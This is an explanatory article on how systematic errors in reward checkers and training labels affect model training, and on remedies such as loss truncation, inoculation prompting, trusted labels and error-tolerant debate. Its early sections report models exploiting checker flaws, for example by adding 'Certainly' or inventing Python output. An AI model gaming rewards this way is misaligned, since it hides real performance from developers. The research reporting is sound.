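For math and programming, developers often replace the human rater with a checker, a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code on tests. Fatigue and flattery don't affect a checker, but it still makes mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of these mistakes and found that their structure matters more than their rate.

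In a common training method, a model writes several answers to each question, and each answer counts as good or bad relative to the average reward of the group. Let *r*₊ be the probability that the checker rejects a right answer and *r*₋ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If these errors are random, right answers earn an average reward of 1 − *r*₊ and wrong ones *r*₋, so right answers lead by

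1 − *r*₊ − *r*₋.

This is the same factor as for noisy labels, so random errors weaken the signal without reversing it as long as the two error rates sum to less than one. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, because subtracting the group's average removes it.

The subtraction can't remove an error that affects only some answers in the group. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by adding mistakes to a perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows how often the trained models answered new questions correctly.

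| Errors in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common math format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

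Before training, the models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time when they sampled each word according to its probability. Random errors mostly just slowed their progress. The checker that rejected a particular format also mostly just slowed it, because the models learned to avoid that format and then continued to improve. When a more extreme version of the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to solve the problems in Chinese.

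The worst results came from errors that a model could exploit to earn a reward. When the error rewarded the word "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and still did the arithmetic. Soon almost every answer earned the full reward, so the reward no longer pushed the models to become more accurate. When the error rewarded the word "python", the models wrote Python code and made up its output, since they couldn't run it. The reward reinforced this habit, and the models stopped doing the arithmetic properly.

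A checker's error rate at the start of training therefore predicted the outcome poorly. At first, the models used the word "python" only occasionally, so the checker made few errors. In another test, the researchers compared a checker that accepted approximate answers both above and below the right one with a checker that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first but did more damage, especially to OLMo. One-sided errors reward a consistent bias toward guessing too high or too low, which errors on both sides do not.

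The model also has to come across the mistake during training before it can exploit it. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with an instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" during training, and it learned about as well as it did with a perfect checker. The original models didn't exploit the mistake either when the checker rewarded "python" only half the time. Rare phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers, such as "let me verify", often did no harm, because training on right answers made them even rarer.

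These are artificial errors on a single arithmetic task, but real checkers have similar weaknesses. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) argues that checkers' errors in practice are systematic, and tests for them by rewriting correct answers in equivalent forms, so any rejection must be a mistake. According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare answers with a solution mostly err by rejecting correct ones, for example when they fail to match 1/2 with 0.5. Language models used as checkers more often accept wrong answers.

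The second kind of mistake has caused collapses like the one with "python". In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model judged the answers and tended to approve any that began like a line of reasoning. After training, 94% of the outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly because the judge approved empty answers.

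Exploitable errors don't always cause this much damage. One set of programming tests accepted many wrong programs, which raised the reward during training, but the trained model did just as well on better tests. Random errors, meanwhile, can seriously damage some models. In a different study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed, although the theory predicts that it should only have learned more slowly. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a math benchmark with 40% reversed, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct.

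Some of the apparent robustness to random errors may also come from the choice of models and tests. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21 percentage points on the same math benchmark when its rewards were random, compared with 29 points when they were correct. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen many of the problems. Egashira and colleagues avoided this by generating new sums, and found the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses in OLMo as in Qwen.

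## What removes consistent errors, and what does it cost?

Developers usually can't remove a consistent error using only the labels that contain it, because several accounts of the truth can fit the same labels, as in the hospital example. They need other information, which some remedies get from what the model has already learned and others get from people who check answers.

### Skipping the examples with the highest loss

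Kang and Hashimoto proposed loss truncation to stop models from learning to invent details like the "Thursday" in the Microsoft headline. The model first trains on all the data, because losses mean little at the start and even a bad headline can teach fluent English. The training program then tracks recent losses and skips every example whose loss is above a cutoff. For headlines, Kang and Hashimoto skipped the 60% with the highest losses.

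This works if unsupported facts are hard to predict. The researchers read 300 headlines and found that 35% contained facts missing from the article. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. But the cutoff removes 60 of every 100 headlines, and only 35 of every 100 contain unsupported facts, so at least 25 of the 60 removed are good.

Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information came from the article. The new method scored 3.79, compared with 3.51 for a standard search for likely headlines and 3.63 for the human-written ones. Besides truncation, the method sampled many headlines per article and picked one from the tenth with the lowest loss, which cut a measure of variety from 0.88 to 0.12. The workers didn't rate the factual accuracy of the truncated model without this sampling step, so it is unclear how much truncation itself contributed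 to the score.

A filter that removes labels with high loss can't find an error that the model has learned to predict. Suppose raters wrongly marked 45 of 50 sarcastic reviews "positive" and correctly marked the other five "negative". A model that has learned this pattern gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, so each wrong label has a loss of 0.11 and each correct one has a loss of 2.30. The filter would remove the five correct labels and keep the 45 errors.

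Brodley and Friedl (2011; first published in 1999) warned in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* that classifiers may fit systematic noise, and that a test set labeled in the same way would hide the problem. Their filter trains several kinds of classifier on part of the data, then has them vote on which labels in the rest are wrong. It improved accuracy when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. If three classifiers each overlook 20% of wrong labels independently, a majority vote overlooks only about 10%. But if all three have learned the same mistake, they overlook the same wrong labels, and voting doesn't help catch them.

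Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested loss truncation on five collections of summaries and simplified texts. They also tried deleting every target sentence that contained a name, number or date missing from the input. The table shows the share of outputs with at least one such unsupported item, from one training run per setting.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Loss truncation | Unsupported sentences deleted |
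|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical abstracts) | 69.3% | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| ASSET (general sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1% | 58.8% | 32.0% |
| XSum (news) | 76.9% | 72.6% | 70.0% |

The method helped everywhere but left many unsupported details, mainly because bad targets had only slightly higher loss than good ones. After one pass through XSum, the average loss was 0.049 for bad targets and 0.043 for good ones. Many Cochrane summaries include "The evidence is current to" followed by a date that the abstract doesn't give, and models learned to write this sentence with wrong dates. Only the date is hard to predict, and the predictable words around it keep the average loss low.

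Flores and Cohan therefore tried a cutoff based only on the losses for names, numbers and similar items. On Cochrane, this lowered the rate further, from 42.7% to 20.6%. But word overlap with the reference summaries fell from 37.6 to 21.8, and an automatic measure of faithfulness also fell, so the summaries may have become worse in other ways.

Deleting sentences worked best on the CNN/DailyMail summaries. XSum summaries have only one sentence each, so deleting sentences there removed whole examples and nearly half of the training data. The starting model had also trained on XSum, so it may have learned to add details before the researchers cleaned the data. Comparing names and numbers also misses other unsupported claims, such as an invented motive.

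### Training toward the model's own answers

The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used in their weak-to-strong experiments goes further than a filter. Instead of skipping a doubtful label, it partly replaces the label with the student's own answer:

loss = (1 − *α*) × (cross-entropy with the supervisor's label) + *α* × (cross-entropy with the student's own answer).

The student's own answer is its current prediction, turned into a definite yes or no. If the supervisor's label is "yes" and the student leans toward "no", the loss is lowest when the student gives "no" a probability of *α*, so with *α* = 0.75 the student keeps answering "no".

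With this loss, students recovered about 80% of the performance gap on the language tasks. The loss needs no correct labels, but it helps only if the student is right more often than its supervisor where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 200 yes-or-no questions and the student is right on 140. If it keeps all its answers, it avoids 140 of the supervisor's mistakes but reinforces 60 of its own. If it were right on only 60, the loss would cause more errors than it prevented.

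The student's answers also change during training. Once the student starts to copy a mistake, the confidence loss reinforces that mistake as the student's own answer. This may be why the method helped so little when every question included the weak model's opinion.

### Marking how loose each target is

Filtering and deletion both discard text that could teach a model something useful. Filippova instead keeps every biography in WikiBio and adds one of five tags, called control codes, to indicate how much of the biography its table fails to support. After training, the developers always give the model the tag for the best-supported biographies.

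One way to assign the tags is to count the words in the biography that don't appear in the table. Another is to compare two models, one with access to the table and one without. A word counts as unsupported if the model with the table predicts a different word and the model without the table assigns the actual word a higher probability than the model with the table does. The second method can allow for reasonable inferences, such as that someone who played for several football clubs was a footballer.

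People judged the results for 200 tables.

| Training method | Faithful biographies | Table cells covered | Fluent biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 51% | 4.5 | 90% |
| Tags from word overlap | 76% | 4.3 | 93% |
| Tags from two models | 66% | 4.5 | 96% |

Accuracy therefore improved with little or no loss of detail. A model trained on only the cleanest fifth of the data did worse on automatic measures. It covered less of the table, and its overlap with the reference biographies fell from 41.0 to 31.9.

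The tags don't have to be perfect. In the earlier example, 60% of biographies name a birthplace that the table doesn't give. Suppose there are two tags, "clean" and "loose", and each biography has a 10% chance of getting the wrong one. Then 14% of the biographies tagged "clean" name a birthplace. When given the "clean" tag, a model that samples will name one 14% of the time instead of 60%, and a model that always takes the most likely next step will never name one.

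Comparing two models has the same weakness as filtering by loss. If writers called every politician "respected", the model with the table would learn to predict the word, and the method would treat it as supported. Counting words would catch this addition but also penalize harmless rewording.

### Asking for the fault during training

Developers who know what is wrong with their training data can add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the fault, leave the answers unchanged, and remove the instruction when people use the model. Wichers et al. and Tan et al. separately tested this method in 2025, and both called it inoculation prompting.

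Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. They propose that the instruction makes answering in Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. If the model would write Spanish with probability 0.01 without the instruction and 0.8 with it, adding the instruction lowers the initial loss on that choice from 4.6 to 0.2.

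Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt but didn't solve the problem. They tried four training instructions that asked for such programs. With two of them, the trained model wrote more correct solutions than the original model, even though every training example was faulty. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come just from using different prompts during and after training.

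The prompt's wording matters a great deal. In one test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made a model less likely to agree with wrong answers to math problems, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt far less effective. Wichers and colleagues also found signs that the protection weakens with longer training. In two of six models, the method made the fault more common when a user asked for it.

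The fault can also return under prompts that don't ask for it. Dubiński and colleagues tried the method on models that had learned details of Hitler's biography. Without a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model), misaligned answers fell from 11% to 2%, but they rose to 13% with some system prompts that differed from the one used in training. A developer who tested only without a system prompt would have missed this.

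Suppressing a fault also doesn't teach the right behavior. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, on a math test rebuilt to rule out shortcuts, inoculation prompting rarely led models to correct a user's false claim, which requires both rejecting the claim and giving the right answer.

Another drawback is that the model may tie good habits, as well as bad ones, to the training prompt. Riché and Warncke found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that varying the prompt's wording during training can restore a wanted habit, but also brings back some of the unwanted one.

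Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, lessen this drawback with a small number of clean examples. In one of their datasets, answers about extreme sports combine useful history with dangerous advice. The researchers pair the 5% of examples that they know contain no dangerous advice with varied prompts that don't ask for it. They repeat these examples until these make up a quarter of the training data, and add a request for dangerous advice to all the other examples.

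In all six setups, the fault appeared less often under ordinary prompts than with the original method, and on average the models kept more of the wanted behavior. Repeating the 5% worked about as well as using 25% or 50% distinct clean examples without repetition. Mistakenly sorting a faulty example as clean made the fault noticeably more common, while requesting the fault in a clean example did little damage. The researchers tested only random sorting mistakes and warn that a real classifier might consistently miss subtle faults.

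Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. For models that learn from rewards, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a finding that the method only partly prevents them from exploiting mistakes in the reward.

### A small set of checked labels

A developer can find an unknown fault with a small set of reliable labels. In the example where 5% of reviews are sarcastic and raters misread all of them, a developer who checks reviews at random needs to check 59 for a 95% chance of including at least one sarcastic review. One mistake doesn't show a pattern, so the developer can then check ten more sarcastic reviews, and will find all ten mislabeled.

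*Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) shows with an example why a program can't find consistent label errors by changing one label at a time. A script has labeled all five cars in a training set as animals, and the trained classifier then classifies a new car as an animal. Correcting any one label doesn't change that result, because the other four cars are still labeled as animals. The program has to consider changing several labels together.

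In *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) find likely errors by searching for the smallest set of label changes that would make a newly trained model agree with the checked items. An expert then reviews the proposed changes. In one test, the researchers took 100 points that followed a wave and turned one peak, made up of 24 points, upside down. Three checked points near one side of the peak were enough for the method to flag errors across all of it.

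They also simulated an annotator with poor eyesight by having a network label blurred images of digits. Of the 400 labels, 133 were wrong. With 160 checked images, the method found the right label for more than half of these errors in fewer than 200 proposed changes. However, 160 checks plus nearly 200 reviews is almost as much work as checking all 400 images. The method would save much more work on a large dataset, but the 2018 version could handle only a few thousand examples.

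Checked items can't reveal a consistent error if none of them come from the cases it affects. In a toy example, past hiring decisions were biased against well-educated candidates from one background. Checking only candidates from the favored background would turn up no errors. The method can also flag correct labels if the model is too simple for the task, because its predictions then differ from the checked labels even where the training labels are right.

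Developers also have to decide how many reliable labels to buy. Suppose they have $2,000 to estimate what share of one kind of case is positive, and the true share is close to one half. A cheap label costs $1 and a reliable one $20. With 2,000 cheap labels, the chance error is about 1.1 percentage points, but the estimate also includes any bias in the labels. With 100 reliable labels, the chance error is about 5 points and there is no bias. The reliable labels are therefore better if the cheap ones are biased by more than about 4.9 points. With a budget of $20,000, this threshold falls to about 1.5 points, because buying more labels reduces chance error but not bias.

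Buying both kinds of label can be better still. Suppose 10% of the cheap labels are wrong, always in the same direction. For the same $2,000, the developers could buy both for 70 cases, use them to measure the bias, and subtract it from an estimate based on cheap labels for 530 other cases.

| Purchase | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2,000 cheap labels | 10.1 |
| 100 reliable labels | 5.0 |
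| 70 cases with both labels, 530 with a cheap label only | 4.2 |

The best number of each type of measurement is generally proportional to √(*v*/*c*), where *v* is its variance from case to case and *c* is its price. The rarer the cheap labels' mistakes, the fewer reliable labels the developers need to measure them. But this calculation covers only one kind of case. If the bias differs between kinds of case, the developers need reliable labels for each kind and have to know which kinds to separate.

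### "Not stated" and rewards for supported claims

Developers can write "not stated" or "I don't know" in the target when the input or the model can't supply a fact, but they first have to find out which facts those are.

Training Gekhman and colleagues' model on "I don't know" targets removed five times as many wrong answers as right ones. This trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. A medical service would presumably accept it, but someone brainstorming café names might not.

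This remedy doesn't correct consistent mistakes in the answers. If the dataset's answer is wrong and the model knows the right one, the method counts the fact as unknown and would teach the model to decline a question it could have answered. If the model shares the mistake, the method counts the fact as known and leaves the wrong answer in the training data.

Developers can also reward claims that a judge finds in the source and penalize those it doesn't. If a supported claim earns 1 point and an unsupported one loses 4, including a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being supported is above 80%. A summary might have room for ten details, five with a 95% chance of being supported and five with a 70% chance. Including all ten gives 8.25 supported details and 1.75 unsupported ones on average. Under this reward, the model would include only the first five, for an average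 of 4.75 supported and 0.25 unsupported, so it would leave out 3.5 supported details to avoid 1.5 unsupported ones.

Real models have also lost detail. Adapted captions made LLaVA-7B's descriptions less complete, and rewarding verbalizers for accuracy throughout training made their descriptions vague. A smaller penalty for errors would preserve more detail but also leave more errors. If the judge accepts any claim with an exact date, training rewards the model for adding dates.

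### A debate that allows for human mistakes

All of these checks fail if the people or programs doing the checking share the mistake. In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute proposed a form of AI debate designed for cases where some human answers are wrong. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a hard question, breaking it into smaller questions until the dispute depends on a few that people can answer directly. But if people are consistently wrong about one kind of question, a dishonest debater can steer the argument toward questions of that kind.

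The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions, but not that we know which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a share *ε* of all questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win exactly when no set of errors of that size would defeat all her arguments. Suppose *ε* is 1% and her claim follows from any one of three arguments, each of which depends on a different kind of question that makes up 0.5% of all questions. Bob can overrule two of them, and Alice wins with the third. With only two arguments she would lose, even if both were sound. Protecting against human mistakes in this way therefore means rejecting some true claims.

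Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so the researchers suggest having a frozen copy of Bob decide whether to mark each question. They can test this copy on randomly drawn questions to check that it stays within the limit. But the copy has to be prepared for every question that might come up later, which could be very hard.

The researchers themselves raise a more serious objection, which is that *ε* must be a share of some particular set of questions. If that set is the questions people ordinarily answer, the assumption may be reasonable, but trained debaters may end up asking very unusual questions. These could make up less than 1% of ordinary questions, so people could be wrong about nearly all of them without violating the assumption. Bob could then overrule nearly every answer in the debate, and Alice would rarely win. If the set is instead the questions that come up in debates,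 Bob's allowance is the right size, but there is less reason to believe that people are usually right about those questions.

A reader of the proposal made a related point with an extreme example. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, and the judge can answer this question for any program. Only a tiny share of the judge's possible answers bear on this program, so Bob could overrule all of them.

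It is also unclear how to choose *ε*. For some questions, developers could pay teams of experts to spend more time on a sample and count how often the ordinary answers were wrong. Where no better answers exist, the researchers suggest raising *ε* until the debates stop producing useful results, then lowering it a little. That would show how much error the method can tolerate, but not how much error people make. The proposal is theoretical so far, and its guarantee assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.
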